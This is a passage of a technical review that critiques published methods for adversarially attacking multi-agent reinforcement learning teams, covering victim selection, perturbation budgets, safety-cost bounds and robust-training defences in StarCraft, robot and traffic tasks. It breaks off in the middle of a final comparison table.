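Li and colleagues describe the transform as exact and argue that their decomposition preserves the optimal set of victims, but the derivation holds Q_i at its values for the undisturbed team, so it ignores how an attack changes the value of later actions. It also allows perturbations that no change of policy could produce. Action probabilities sum to 1, so an adversary can make one action more likely only by making others less likely, which does no harm if all the actions are equally good. The penalty is positive even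 then, because ‖Q_i‖ depends on the size of the values, not on how much they differ. An agent in a rewarding position can therefore look vulnerable even if its choice of action hardly matters.

The estimate's predictions nevertheless correlated strongly with the results of attacks that Li and colleagues trained (r = 0.97 in one environment and 0.91 in another). The correlation would be most convincing among sets of the same size, since it is easy to predict that more attackers do more harm.

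Two selectors use the estimate. The greedy selector (a rule for choosing victims, not a greedy attack in the earlier sense) starts with no victims and repeatedly adds the agent that causes the largest predicted drop in the team's average value. Choosing 32 agents out of 64 this way takes at most 1,552 comparisons, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets. The learned selector also adds one agent at a time, but it is trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the total drop over all k choices, so it can accept a smaller drop now for a larger one later.

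### Results with full control

Li and colleagues tested both selectors in three environments. In Battle, two armies fight on a grid, and the attack targets one of them. In Taxi, taxis should spread out to match demand. Vicsek is a rule-based model of a flock whose members align their direction with their neighbours'. The teams had 50 to 400 members, and the adversary fully controlled 4 to 72 per cent of them (ε = 1).

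Each selector did more harm than all five alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. The alternatives included random choice, RTCA, and picking the agents that can observe the most others. This last rule did poorly in Battle, where those agents stand in the middle of the crowd and the fighting happens at the front. The gain over random choice varied a lot. With 18 victims among 144 agents in Battle, the army's reward was 731 when the victims were random and 505 when the learned selector chose them. With 8 victims among 64 agents, the rewards were 298 and 282, a difference well within the variation between runs.

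Two results call for caution. In Battle with 32 victims among 64 agents, the learned selector lowered the reward to −930, compared with −214 for the greedy selector and −153 for random choice. No other task shows such a large gap, so the −930 may be a misprint, although the count of 17 does not depend on it. In Taxi, the score rises steeply with the number of attackers, even though Li and colleagues treat a lower score as a stronger attack. Taxi scores are therefore comparable only between selectors that attack the same number of agents.

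### Partial budgets

Li and colleagues also limited the adversary's control to ε = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, always with half of the agents as victims. The table shows rewards, where a lower reward means more harm. "Best rival" is the strongest of the five alternatives in each row.

| Task | ε | Random victims | Best rival | Greedy selector | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 32 of 64 | 0.3 | 192 | 107 | 92 | 79 |
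| | 0.5 | 199 | 95 | 83 | 78 |
| | 0.7 | 167 | 78 | 74 | 55 |
| Battle, 72 of 144 | 0.3 | 277 | −88 | 40 | −152 |
| | 0.5 | 92 | −138 | −150 | −244 |
| | 0.7 | −116 | −298 | −339 | −406 |
| Taxi, 25 of 50 | 0.3 | 484 | 472 | 462 | 453 |
| | 0.5 | 461 | 429 | 430 | 407 |
| | 0.7 | 449 | 381 | 331 | 352 |
| Taxi, 50 of 100 | 0.3 | 800 | 797 | 779 | 757 |
| | 0.5 | 793 | 772 | 751 | 722 |
| | 0.7 | 859 | 762 | 723 | 711 |

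In both Battle tasks and the larger Taxi task, attacking agents chosen by the learned selector at ε = 0.3 did more harm than attacking random agents at ε = 0.7. So a tester who raises the budget but still picks victims at random can miss failures that a much weaker attack on the right agents would cause. But in Taxi at ε = 0.3, selection lowered the score by only about 5 or 6 per cent.

The learned selector beat the greedy selector in eleven of the twelve rows and every other alternative in all twelve. Li and colleagues explain that it captures how attackers reinforce one another, and that this matters more when there are many attackers and each has little control. The experiments do not separate the number of attackers from the amount of control each has, because every partial-budget test attacks half the team. With half the team attacked at full control, the learned selector also beat the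 greedy one in Battle and Taxi. A test that attacks few agents with small budgets would show whether the budget itself makes a difference.

### What the average budget conceals

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the value estimate, which doesn't distinguish between particular combinations of victims. An agent's predicted value depends on its own budget and on ξ, and ξ is the same for every set of k victims with equal budgets. For example, eight victims in a 64-agent army give ξ = 0.125 whether they are at the front or the rear.

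The consequence for selection follows from the equation for V_i. Let W_i be the discounted sum of ‖Q_i‖ that agent i can expect from its starting state. The predicted harm of a set K, averaged over the team, is then

(1/N)·[ ξ·Σ_{all i} W_i + ε·(1 + ξ)·Σ_{i∈K} W_i ]

Only the second sum depends on who is in K, and it is largest for the k agents with the highest W_i, which the greedy selector finds by sorting. The estimate is easy to maximize because it ignores the overlaps that make the original problem NP-hard. Under this formula, the worst pair of victims always includes the worst single victim, which is false for A, B and C.

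If the networks had learned the equation perfectly, the learned selector could at best have tied with the greedy one, so its lead must come from something else, perhaps errors in the networks. The published pseudocode also replaces the penalty formula with a numerical search, which could change the ranking of agents as ξ grows and somewhat favor a selector that plans ahead. Even then, the selector would be ranking individual agents rather than finding dangerous combinations of them.

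The same gap affects Li and colleagues' maps of how one compromised agent harms its teammates. They calculate the harm to agent i as the fall in V_i when ξ rises from 0 to 1/N, and report that in Battle this harm is greatest for agents in the attacker's row. But the formula omits the attacker's position, so the map would be the same whichever teammate was compromised. The map can show which agents are sensitive to a disturbance somewhere in the team, but not which agents a particular attacker disrupts.

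None of this invalidates the experimental results, because Li and colleagues trained a real adversary on every chosen set before scoring it. The rankings evidently identify harmful agents. Sets of agents with strong interactions might do even more harm, and testing every subset of a smaller team of agents could show whether they do.

### What a random-victim and a worst-victim score support

A random-victim score, given with its standard error, estimates how well the team copes on average with faults that strike regardless of an agent's role. It is a poor guide to whether a few rare subsets of agents would make the team collapse if attacked. If an evaluator attacks n random subsets and the team never collapses, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of all subsets would make it collapse under the same attack. With 300 subsets the limit is 1 per cent, but for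 8 victims among 64 agents that is still about 44 million subsets. With five subsets the exact limit is 45 per cent.

A worst-victim score from a search instead shows that the team's reward can fall at least this low. One harmful set of agents is enough to establish that, however the search found it. The reward could still fall further, since the selector may have missed the worst set or the adversary may have trained badly on it. Testing every set is the only way to be sure the worst one wasn't missed, and it is feasible for small teams. At 1.4 hours per set, attacking all 252 sets of five agents in a team of ten would take about 15 days on one machine.

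Comparing two teams by their worst-victim scores is riskier than comparing them by their random-victim scores. An evaluator can draw the same random subsets for both teams, but a search for the worst victims may work better on one team and make it look more fragile. Reporting the random-victim score alongside the searched one at least exposes a search that has failed. Li and colleagues' method was not the best on one of its 18 tasks, Taxi with 16 victims among 100 agents. There, random victims did more damage than the learned selector's victims, leaving the team with a score of 172 rather than 187.

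## More agents or larger perturbations

A tester can make a test harsher by perturbing more agents or by enlarging each agent's perturbation. Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison of scopes changed both together, so it did not separate their effects. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of perturbed agents m and the budget ε separately, and measured both reward and violations of a safety rule. They concluded that perturbing more agents tends to increase violations more than enlarging the perturbation does. Their experiments give this conclusion some support, but their mathematical bound gives it very little.

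### Reward under a safety limit

Safe MARL keeps two scores. The reward still measures how well the team does its task, while a safety cost counts violations, such as each step at which a robot comes too close to an obstacle. Training looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ c_i for every agent i

where C_i is agent i's safety cost and c_i is its limit. Each C_i depends on the joint action, so an agent can incur a cost through a teammate's mistake. Zhu and colleagues add the agents' costs together and report the total.

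*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) formulated the problem this way and introduced two of the four algorithms that Zhu and colleagues attack. MACPO updates the agents one after another, in small steps that should keep the cost within its limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, and the weight grows while the team exceeds the limit. The other two algorithms are closely related. HASAC-Lag penalises the average cost, while WCMASAC, from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), penalises the average cost over only the worst outcomes.

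MACPO guarantees in theory that the team meets its constraints at every update. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that sampling error and approximations weaken this guarantee in practice, so a trained team may still violate its constraints in some episodes. The guarantee also applies only to unperturbed teams.

### Why single-agent effects need not add up

To compare one victim with several, Zhu and colleagues use the cost critic Q_c(s, a), a network that estimates the safety cost to come if the team takes joint action a now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Let Δ_joint be the rise in Q_c when all m victims change their actions together, and Δ_i the rise when only victim i does. The non-separable coupling is the difference

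Δ_coupling = Δ_joint − Σ_i Δ_i

In this example, three cars travel in a line, with A in front, B behind it and an unperturbed third car at the back. The table gives made-up values of Q_c.

| | B keeps its speed | B brakes | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its speed | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A brakes | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Normally both cars keep their speed, at a cost of 1. A's worst action alone is to brake, which adds 3 because B may run into it. B's worst action alone is also to brake, which adds 3 because of the third car. If both brake, the gap between them stays the same and the cost rises by only 3, rather than the 6 a tester might expect from single-agent tests, so the coupling is −3. The dangerous combination is for A to brake while B accelerates, which adds 11. Separately, these actions add only 3 and 2, so the coupling is +6.

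Single-agent tests therefore give the wrong total here and identify the wrong action for agent B. More generally, Zhu and colleagues prove that the best joint attack adds at least as much cost as combining the actions chosen independently for each victim. This holds for any joint search, since it could always pick those same actions. How much more cost the joint attack adds depends on the task.

If failure has a cost of 1 in the opening constructed example, the coupling between two strongly perturbed agents is +1 under policy R and −1 under policy M. Negative coupling should be common when the cost per step is at most 1, as in two of Zhu and colleagues' three tasks, because a second error during a step that already counts as a violation adds no further cost.

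### Compensation by the other agents

The unperturbed agents may be able to undo part of the harm, and Zhu and colleagues argue that a safety limit makes them do so. Suppose the team is exactly at its limit, and the victims' new actions raise the cost by a small amount x. To get the most reward the limit still allows, the other agents must change their own actions to lower the cost by x, to a first approximation. The argument requires that these agents have some influence on the cost and that the disturbance is small. A team well below its limit does not need to respond this way.

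It also requires agents that recalculate their best response, whereas a deployed policy is fixed. The teammates act at the same time as the victims, so they can react only in later steps, based on what they observe then. The critic Q_c already includes those later reactions, as far as it has learned them, because its values are based on all agents following the usual policy from the next step on.

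The MinMax Attack nevertheless adds an immediate response. It picks the victims' target actions a_M by solving

max over a_M of min over ν of Q(s, a_M, {a_j + ν_j}), with ‖ν_j‖ ≤ α·σ_j

where j runs over the unperturbed agents, ν_j is the change in agent j's action and σ_j is the standard deviation of that action. If one set of target actions has a predicted cost of 12 that the teammates can reduce to 5, and another has 9 that they can reduce only to 8, the attack picks the second. It then searches within the budget ε for false observations that bring each victim's action close to its target.

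The MinMax-C version uses the cost critic for Q. The MinMax-R version uses the reward critic, so it steers the victims towards actions with high predicted reward. The response modelled in MinMax-R therefore lowers reward, which is not what Zhu and colleagues mean by compensation. Even MinMax-C allows for only small changes, about a twentieth of a standard deviation in the driving task, where the attack worked best with α between 0.04 and 0.06. Perhaps the term mainly steers the attack away from target actions that do harm only if the teammates do exactly what the critic expects.

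In the same driving experiment, the method of selecting target actions showed a gain even when there was only one victim, so no coupling between victims was possible. Max-Cost, the main competing method, also optimises all the victims' perturbations jointly through the cost critic. MinMax-C's lead over Max-Cost is therefore not evidence of coupling. Zhu and colleagues publish no measured values of Δ_coupling.

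### A bound with m squared

For one attacked step, Zhu and colleagues prove that the added safety cost is at most

2·m²·ε·L_max·c_ind·(p_unsafe(s) + γ/(1−γ))

Here p_unsafe(s) is the highest probability, over all joint actions, that the next state is unsafe. The other two constants come from the assumptions. L_max limits how sharply a policy responds to its input: a change of size ε in an agent's observation may shift its action probabilities by at most L_max·ε in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. The constant c_ind limits the influence of one agent. Whatever the others do, changing one agent's action may change Q_c by at most

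B_c(s) ≤ c_ind·(p_unsafe(s) + γ/(1−γ))

The proof first bounds the total shift in the victims' policies. Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, these shifts add up to at most m·L_max·ε. Next, changing the victims' actions one after another changes Q_c by at most m·B_c(s). The change in expected cost is at most twice the product of these two bounds, which is 2m²·L_max·B_c(s)·ε.

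An upper bound limits the harm but doesn't show how it grows below that limit, so the square doesn't establish Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that compromising more agents could increase the harm more than enlarging the perturbation. The square comes from the third step of the proof, which treats any shift in the victims' behaviour as if all m of them might switch to their worst actions at once.

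A more careful count, which is not in the paper, avoids this. Switch the victims from their normal to their perturbed policies one at a time. Each switch shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most L_max·ε and can change Q_c by at most B_c(s), so it adds at most L_max·ε·B_c(s) to the expected cost. After m switches the total is at most

m·ε·L_max·B_c(s)

This bound is linear in m, follows from the same assumptions and is smaller than the published bound by a factor of 2m. It remains linear under positive coupling because B_c(s) must hold whatever the other agents do, so it already covers errors that agents make together.

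Three of the four algorithms use γ = 0.99. With that value, and with L_max, c_ind and p_unsafe all set to 1 for illustration, the published bound at ε = 0.06 is 12 for one victim, 48 for two and 108 for three. The linear version gives 6, 12 and 18. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted cost of a whole episode cannot exceed 100, so the published bound for three victims is higher than any cost that could occur. The published bound also hardly depends on how close the team is to danger, because p_unsafe contributes at most 1 to a bracketed sum of 100.

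The bound for a whole episode is even looser. It assumes that the undisturbed team stays within the safety limit, then adds to that limit a term in m³ε² because perturbed actions lead the team into unfamiliar states. With the same illustrative values, a single victim raises the bound by more than 15,000. This is too high for any experiment to contradict the bound or confirm the growth rate it suggests.

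The first assumption suits policies that choose actions at random from a smooth distribution, but it fails for policies that always pick one exact value from a continuous range. Even a tiny change in that value moves the total variation from 0 to 1, so no finite L_max exists.

### One, two and three agents in a pair of robot hands

The most complete results come from a task in which six agents control two robot hands that turn a pair of objects around each other. The team incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which the fourth finger of the first hand moves too far. Zhu and colleagues perturbed one, two or three agents at ε = 0.06 per feature. The table shows how much cost each attack added compared with the undisturbed team, calculated from the averages in their paper.

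| Algorithm and attack | Cost without attack | Added, m = 1 | Added, m = 2 | Added, m = 3 | Reward without attack | Reward, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO, MinMax-C | 66.1 | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 526.3 | 537.6 |
| MACPO, MinMax-R | 66.1 | 29.3 | 41.6 | 56.4 | 526.3 | 567.2 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, MinMax-C | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 626.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, MinMax-R | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.9 | 618.7 | 653.1 |
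| WCMASAC, MinMax-C | 7.2 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 632.9 | 634.9 |
| WCMASAC, MinMax-R | 7.2 | 3.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 632.9 | 660.5 |
| HASAC-Lag, MinMax-C | 26.9 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 | 542.7 | 552.4 |
| HASAC-Lag, MinMax-R | 26.9 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 542.7 | 586.4 |

Attacking three agents always did more harm than attacking one. Because the victims are chosen at random, the average harm from attacking three would be three times the average from attacking one if the harms from individual agents added up. In five of the eight rows, it is less than that. Only MAPPO-Lagrangian under MinMax-R shows at least the ninefold increase that quadratic growth would produce, with the added cost rising from 0.5 to 12.9.

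That exception matters more than the average. The Max-Reward attack also steers towards high reward but does not model compensation. It shows the same pattern on this team, with costs of 0.0 for one victim, 0.2 for two and 9.4 for three. Testing this team with Max-Reward on single agents would therefore have made it look perfectly safe.

These averages are noisy. The published confidence intervals and p-values imply five paired runs per comparison. If the spreads in the results are standard deviations over those runs, MinMax-C's rise from one victim to three is about 1 standard error for MACPO and 2.8 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, with the others in between. The rise appears in all four cases, so a real increase is likely, but how it depends on the number of victims is uncertain. The paper's statistical tests compare MinMax with the older attacks at a given m and do not test the effect of m.

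Another doubt arises because only one finger can break the cost rule. Suppose one of the six agents controls that finger and the others have no influence on it. An attack on m random agents would then include that agent with probability m/6, so the average cost would triple as the number of victims rose from one to three, even though only one agent affects it. With the scores for each set of victims, a tester could distinguish this case from one in which every victim contributes to the cost.

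The effect of scope also depends on the algorithm. For MACPO, random noise in three agents' observations added 62.7 to the cost, almost as much as MinMax-C did, so choosing the perturbation carefully made almost no difference. For MAPPO-Lagrangian, random noise added no cost with one, two or three victims, and for WCMASAC, the cost under noise fell slightly, from 8.8 to 8.1, as the number of victims grew. Because WCMASAC focuses on the worst outcomes, its cost before any attack was much lower than HASAC-Lag's, but MinMax-C with three victims added nearly the same amount to both.

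### The running robot, and the effect of ε

The safe version of HalfCheetah, again with six agents, puts the running robot in a corridor with moving obstacles. Each step within a set distance of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. With ε = 0.08, the cost rose with the number of victims, m, for all four algorithms. It rose most steeply under the two attacks that steer towards high reward, which largely preserved the reward. Random noise and Maximal Action Difference, which changes behaviour as much as possible, often made the reward collapse when they hit more agents. Under Maximal Action Difference, the cost was also lower and rose less consistently with m.

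Enlarging ε had less effect. For MACPO, both cost and reward fluctuated without a clear trend once ε passed 0.04, whereas adding victims generally raised the cost. In a similar test of MAPPO-Lagrangian the cost hardly responded to ε, and the clearest increase came between one victim and three while the reward stayed roughly flat. (The appendix files this last result under HalfCheetah but describes it as coming from another environment.)

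In the hand task, a larger ε sometimes reduced the harm. Against WCMASAC, the attack did the most harm at an ε of around 0.06 when it had two or three victims. A perfect adversary would never do worse with a larger budget, since it could leave the extra unused, so the peak reflects either noise or a limit of the attack. MinMax chooses its target actions without regard to ε and uses the budget only to induce them. Once ε is large enough to do that, increasing it further doesn't help, whereas adding a victim gives the attack another action to control.

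The finding that m matters more than ε may hold only when ε is large enough. At ε = 0, attacking more agents has no effect, so there must be some range of small budgets in which increasing ε hurts the team more than attacking another agent does. Where that range ends will depend on the team and the attack.

Zhu and colleagues' results for the hands stop at three victims out of six, well short of an all-agent test.

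### Harm that the reward does not show

In every row of the table above, the team earned more reward with three perturbed agents than with none. Under MinMax-R the gain was between 4 and 8 per cent. Someone who measured only reward would therefore conclude that the attack had helped the team, and in most cases that it helped more as it reached more agents.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, had found the same effect with a single agent. An attack that maximised reward made the agent behave unsafely without lowering its reward. A safety limit usually reduces the reward a team can get, since the fastest way through a corridor, for example, may pass close to the obstacles. A perturbation that makes the team exceed the limit can restore that reward.

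Testers need to record cost as well as reward under attack, as single-agent work such as *TCRL* (2026) already does. They also need to change the search. An adversary that looks for the lowest reward will tend to pass over perturbations that raise both reward and cost, so testers could miss these dangerous cases even if they record the cost. Searching separately for low reward and for high cost, each at several values of m, would cover both.

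How much a reward-only test misses depends on what the reward includes. In the power-grid tasks of the 2025 comparison, the aim is to keep the voltage steady, so a loss of safety should show up in the score. A reward-only test is most likely to miss a loss of safety when designers put safety into a separate constraint, as safe MARL does.

### Other tests that vary the number of victims

In other studies, the number of agents that must be perturbed to do serious harm varies widely. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports that perturbing one well-chosen agent was nearly as effective as an older method that perturbs all of them. In environments with fewer than ten agents, its attack reduced the win rate to zero, so perturbing more agents could not lower it further. The two methods also choose perturbations differently, so the comparison does not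 isolate the effect of m, the number of agents perturbed.

More victims are not always better in training either. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the adversary attacks one agent and then one or more of its teammates. Teams trained against several follow-up victims became more robust than teams trained against one, but learning deteriorated with four. Peng and colleagues, who use hostile bystanders instead of perturbed team members, also found several more effective than one.

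None of these experiments holds the summed budget mε constant, so they don't show whether an adversary does more damage by concentrating its perturbations on a few agents or spreading them across many. An earlier theoretical paper, *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023), addresses a related question. It gives each of several attackers a limited budget, assigns a cost to each attacker-victim pair, and calculates the most harmful allocation of attacks over time.

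The vulnerable-agent paper by Li and colleagues allows a rough comparison, because two of its settings in the Battle game happen to have similar summed budgets. In one, the attacker fully controls an eighth of the army, and in the other it controls half of the army at ε = 0.3.

| Army | Victims | ε | Summed budget | Reward, random victims | Reward, learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 agents | 8 | 1 | 8 | 298 | 282 |
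| 64 agents | 32 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 192 | 79 |
| 144 agents | 18 | 1 | 18 | 731 | 505 |
| 144 agents | 72 | 0.3 | 21.6 | 277 | −152 |

Spreading the control over four times as many agents did more harm in both armies, however the victims were chosen. The wider attack's summed budget was 20 per cent larger, but that probably explains only part of the gap. In the smaller army, going from 8 to 32 fully controlled random victims lowered the reward by about 19 points for each added victim, so the extra 1.6 units of budget would account for about 30 points of the 106-point gap.

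With 32 random victims in the same army, raising ε from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the reward by only 25 points, but full control lowered it by another 320. A tester who stopped at 0.7 would have concluded that ε has little effect on the reward.

A matched test for observation perturbations would take little compute. With six agents and a summed budget of 0.12, one could perturb one agent at 0.12, two at 0.06, three at 0.04 or all six at 0.02, using the same trained policies each time. In the hand task, each attacked step of MinMax took about 0.6 seconds whether it perturbed two agents or four, so running time would not be an obstacle there.

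## When the perturbed agents change during an episode

An adversary can also switch between agents while an episode runs. In a team of ten, it might replace one agent's action at each of ten steps, or a different agent's action each time, or all ten actions in a single step. Each of these attacks replaces ten actions, but they test very different things. If V_t is the set of agents perturbed at step t, the total exposure in agent-steps is

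Σ_t |V_t|

Like the summed budget, this measures how much an attack perturbs, not how much harm it does. It is still worth checking, because an attack that moves between agents may do more harm than the attacks it is compared with only because it perturbs more.

### Attacking an agent and then its helpers

When an adversary disturbs a single agent, that agent's teammates can often adapt by helping it, according to the summary published with the Wolfpack paper at ICML 2025. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes an attack that also targets the helpers. The adversary first picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest estimated team value, Q_tot. For the next three steps, it leaves that agent alone and replaces the actions of m of the agent's teammates in the same way. It runs this sequence once or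 twice per battle, depending on the map.

To identify the helpers, the adversary calculates how much the first attack lowers the team's value,

ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(s, a) − Q_tot(s, ã)

where ã is the joint action after the replacement. It then works out how a training update based on this loss would change each teammate's own action values. A softmax function turns the values before and after the update into probabilities, and the adversary attacks the m teammates whose probabilities change most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

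This rule predicts which teammates will help, but it isn't based on their actual behavior. Deployed agents don't learn during a battle, so the agents that such an update would change most may not be the ones that help the victim. The problem is clearest with VDN, which adds up the agents' values. The first attack changes only the victim's term, so ΔQ_tot contains no information about the teammates. The Wolfpack paper nevertheless reports similar trends with VDN, so the attack may depend less on finding the true helpers than its description suggests. The rule does seem useful with QMIX, where attacking the agents it selected did more harm than attacking the teammates nearest to the first victim.

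The adversary also chooses when to strike. A transformer network predicts the coming states, and from these the adversary estimates D_t, the total fall in team value if the sequence starts at step t. The probability of starting now is

P_t = exp(D_t / T) / Σ_l exp(D_l / T)

where l runs over the current step and the next 19. If D_t is 1 higher than the other 19 values, P_t is almost 1 at T = 0.1, 0.28 at T = 0.5 and 0.05 at T = 10. A very low T prepares a team only for attacks at particular moments, while a very high one spreads the attacks over moments when they do little harm. The experiments used 0.5.

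On six StarCraft maps, QMIX teams won 98.7 per cent of battles on average without an attack. They won 69.6 per cent under EGA, a collection of learned attackers that each target one agent at a time, and 39.4 per cent under Wolfpack. But EGA did more harm than Wolfpack on the map with three Stalkers against three Zealots.

Wolfpack's larger effect does not always come from perturbing several agents at once. The paper states that m must be below ⌊(N−1)/2⌋, but its default values for eight marines (m = 3) and for a mixed team of ten (m = 4) equal this limit, so the limit is presumably inclusive. A team of three then allows only one helper, so Wolfpack never perturbs more than one of its agents per step. Yet in battles of three marines against three, QMIX won only 31.0 per cent under Wolfpack and 66.5 per cent under EGA. The timing of the attack and the switch from one marine to another are more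 likely explanations for this gap.

The defence, WALL, continues a QMIX team's training under the Wolfpack attack, which targets several agents at a time. WALL teams won 93.4 per cent of battles under that attack and 93.6 per cent under EGA, which targets one agent at a time. ROMANCE, a defence that trains against EGA, won 87.5 per cent under EGA but only 59.1 per cent under Wolfpack. Training against attacks on several agents thus transferred to attacks on one much better than the reverse.

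The advantage of training against several helpers, noted earlier, may come partly from the choice of test. The paper tested with the default attack, which has three or four helpers and so favours teams that trained with the same number.

### Cutting the team into two groups

Lee and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares three authors with the Wolfpack paper, split the team into two random groups at the start of each episode and disrupt the interaction between them. Their method is Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning (IBAL). It measures interaction by mutual information:

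I(o′_1, a_1; a_2 | h) = I(o′_1; a_2 | a_1, h) + I(a_1; a_2 | h)

Here a_1 and a_2 are the actions of the two groups, o′_1 is what the first group observes next, and h is the history. The first term on the right measures how much the first group's observations reveal about what the second group did. The second measures how strongly the two groups' actions are correlated. The attack lowers the first term by hiding information and the second by replacing actions.

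The attack hides information by setting to zero the L entries of an agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group. L is 5 or 8 entries per member of that group, depending on the map. In a team of eight marines, a marine cut off from the other seven loses 35 of its 80 entries, the same number that describe its teammates, so it can still see the enemy but not its own side.

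During training the attack masks both groups, so every agent has a perturbed observation at every step. The severity still depends on how the team is split. Isolating one marine stops the agents in 7 of the team's 28 pairs from seeing each other, while splitting the team in half does this to 16 pairs. All eight agents are perturbed in both cases, so the number of perturbed agents doesn't reflect this difference.

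In the action attack, the adversary replaces the first group's actions at each step with probability P_act. It chooses the actions that are least informative about what the second group does, which in the StarCraft examples meant retreating. The default is P_act = 1/K, where K is the largest size allowed for the first group. Lee and colleagues describe this as attacking one agent on average, but with K = 4 and a full group, the adversary replaces four actions at once in a quarter of the steps. With K = 1, their setting on the three smallest maps, P_act is 1, so the adversary replaces the victim's action at every step.

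The average also assumes that the first group is always at its full size. Training draws the size at random from 0 to K, which would halve the average. The evaluation probably did not include empty groups, because QMIX won none of the three-marine battles. With empty groups, it would have faced no attack in half of those battles and won close to half of the total. On the smallest maps, the attack therefore seems to amount to permanently taking over one agent and blocking the view between that agent and the others.

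A simpler test suggests how much of the harm comes from losing that agent. Lee and colleagues also disabled one random unit, so that it stood still for the whole battle. The table shows how often QMIX teams won under each test.

| Map | Team size | One unit disabled | Interaction-breaking attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Three Stalkers | 3 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Two Stalkers, three Zealots | 5 | 0.0% | 3.1% |
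| Eight marines | 8 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| One Colossus, three Stalkers, five Zealots | 9 | 80.8% | 18.8% |
| Mixed team with a medic unit (MMM) | 10 | 51.0% | 0.0% |

On the first four maps, disabling one unit does about as much harm as the full attack, so these maps provide little evidence that broken interaction matters beyond the loss of a team member. The last two maps provide stronger evidence because QMIX performs much better there with one unit disabled than under the attack, although the attack can also replace four units' actions at once.

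IBAL teams, trained under this attack, won 78 to 92 per cent of battles against it on the six maps. The result also holds for another algorithm, MAPPO. With eight marines, an ordinary MAPPO team won 4.7 per cent of battles under the attack, while one with IBAL won 95.0 per cent. In a foraging task with ten agents, the attack cut QMIX's success rate from 97 to 56 per cent, while IBAL's stayed at 95 per cent.

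The evidence that masking is the best observation attack for training is weaker. With eight marines, Lee and colleagues report a win rate of 88.4 per cent after training with masking, 78.1 per cent after training with Gaussian noise on the same entries, and 38.5 per cent after training with a gradient attack. They say these teams were tested with one unit disabled, but their main results give 87.0 per cent for that test and 88.4 per cent for the interaction-breaking attack. The figures for the ten-unit team show the same mismatch. The teams may therefore have been tested against the interaction-breaking attack, in which case the comparison may show only that teams do best against the attack they trained on.

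### A fault that moves between agents

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, allow at most one agent to fail at a time during training. Their method, MARTA, adds a learned "Switcher" that decides at each step whether any agent should fail and, if so, which one. A separate adversary then controls that agent, either at random or to do the most harm. The Switcher maximises

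−E[Σ_t γ^t (R_t + c·F_t)]

where R_t is the team's reward and F_t is 1 if an agent fails at step t and 0 otherwise. Each failure costs the Switcher c, so it triggers one only when it expects the team to lose more than that. If c is close to 0, it can make an agent fail at every step, which tends to teach the team excessive caution. A variant replaces the cost with a fixed budget of failures. In a traffic task where agents must cross junctions without colliding, the Switcher concentrated the failures at the junctions and at the points where agents enter or leave.

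In the tests, an agent fails with probability p at each step. In the easier setting it is always the same agent, while the next harder setting draws an agent anew at each step. At equal p, both settings produce the same expected number of failures, so testing the same team in both would isolate the effect of changing which agent fails. In the main experiments, however, each combination of task and algorithm appears in only one of the two settings.

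MARTA raised the final reward in all twelve of these combinations, by 3 to 117 per cent. The largest percentage gains started from very low rewards. With three marines, the reward rose from 1.14 to 2.45 with QMIX and from 2.57 to 5.57 with VDN. If these rewards are on the benchmark's usual 20-point scale, none of these teams played well. With eight marines, QMIX gained only 0.39 points, less than the standard deviation across the three training runs.

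MARTA and EIR-MAPPO did about equally well when the same agent failed throughout, but MARTA did better in all four environments when any agent could fail at any step. This is probably because EIR-MAPPO's agents assume that the same teammate stays hostile for the whole episode. If the fault moves at random, knowing which agent failed last does not help them predict which will fail next.

The second condition may also have contained more failures. If each of four agents fails independently with probability 0.1 at each step, an average of 0.4 agents fail per step, four times as many as when only one agent can fail. Mguni and colleagues allow simultaneous failures in their hardest setting, so part of EIR-MAPPO's disadvantage could come from the number of failures rather than from failures moving between agents.

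They also compared MARTA with M3DDPG, this time using MADDPG as the base algorithm for both. In a pursuit game with agent failures, MARTA earned more reward than either M3DDPG or plain MADDPG. The shared base algorithm removes the difference that complicated the earlier comparison between M3DDPG and EIR-MAPPO. But the scope and magnitude of the perturbation still change together, because MARTA trains against the complete failure of one agent.

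### How many agent-steps each attack uses

The Wolfpack attack's formal budget counts the steps at which the adversary acts, not the agents it perturbs. Replacing three marines' actions at one step therefore uses no more of the budget than replacing one. With eight marines, a sequence perturbs one agent at the first step and three at each of the next three, or ten agent-steps over four steps. With the mixed team of ten, two sequences, each with four helpers, perturb 26 agent-steps over eight steps. Given the same number of attack steps, EGA would perturb only 4 agent-steps in the first case and 8 in the second, so Wolfpack's advantage could come partly from perturbing more agent-steps.

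The table roughly compares several attacks for eight marines, based on their published settings. It assumes a 30-step battle and an interaction-breaking attack on a first group of four.

| Test | Replaced actions (agent-steps) | Altered observations (agent-steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random attack | 9 | 30 |
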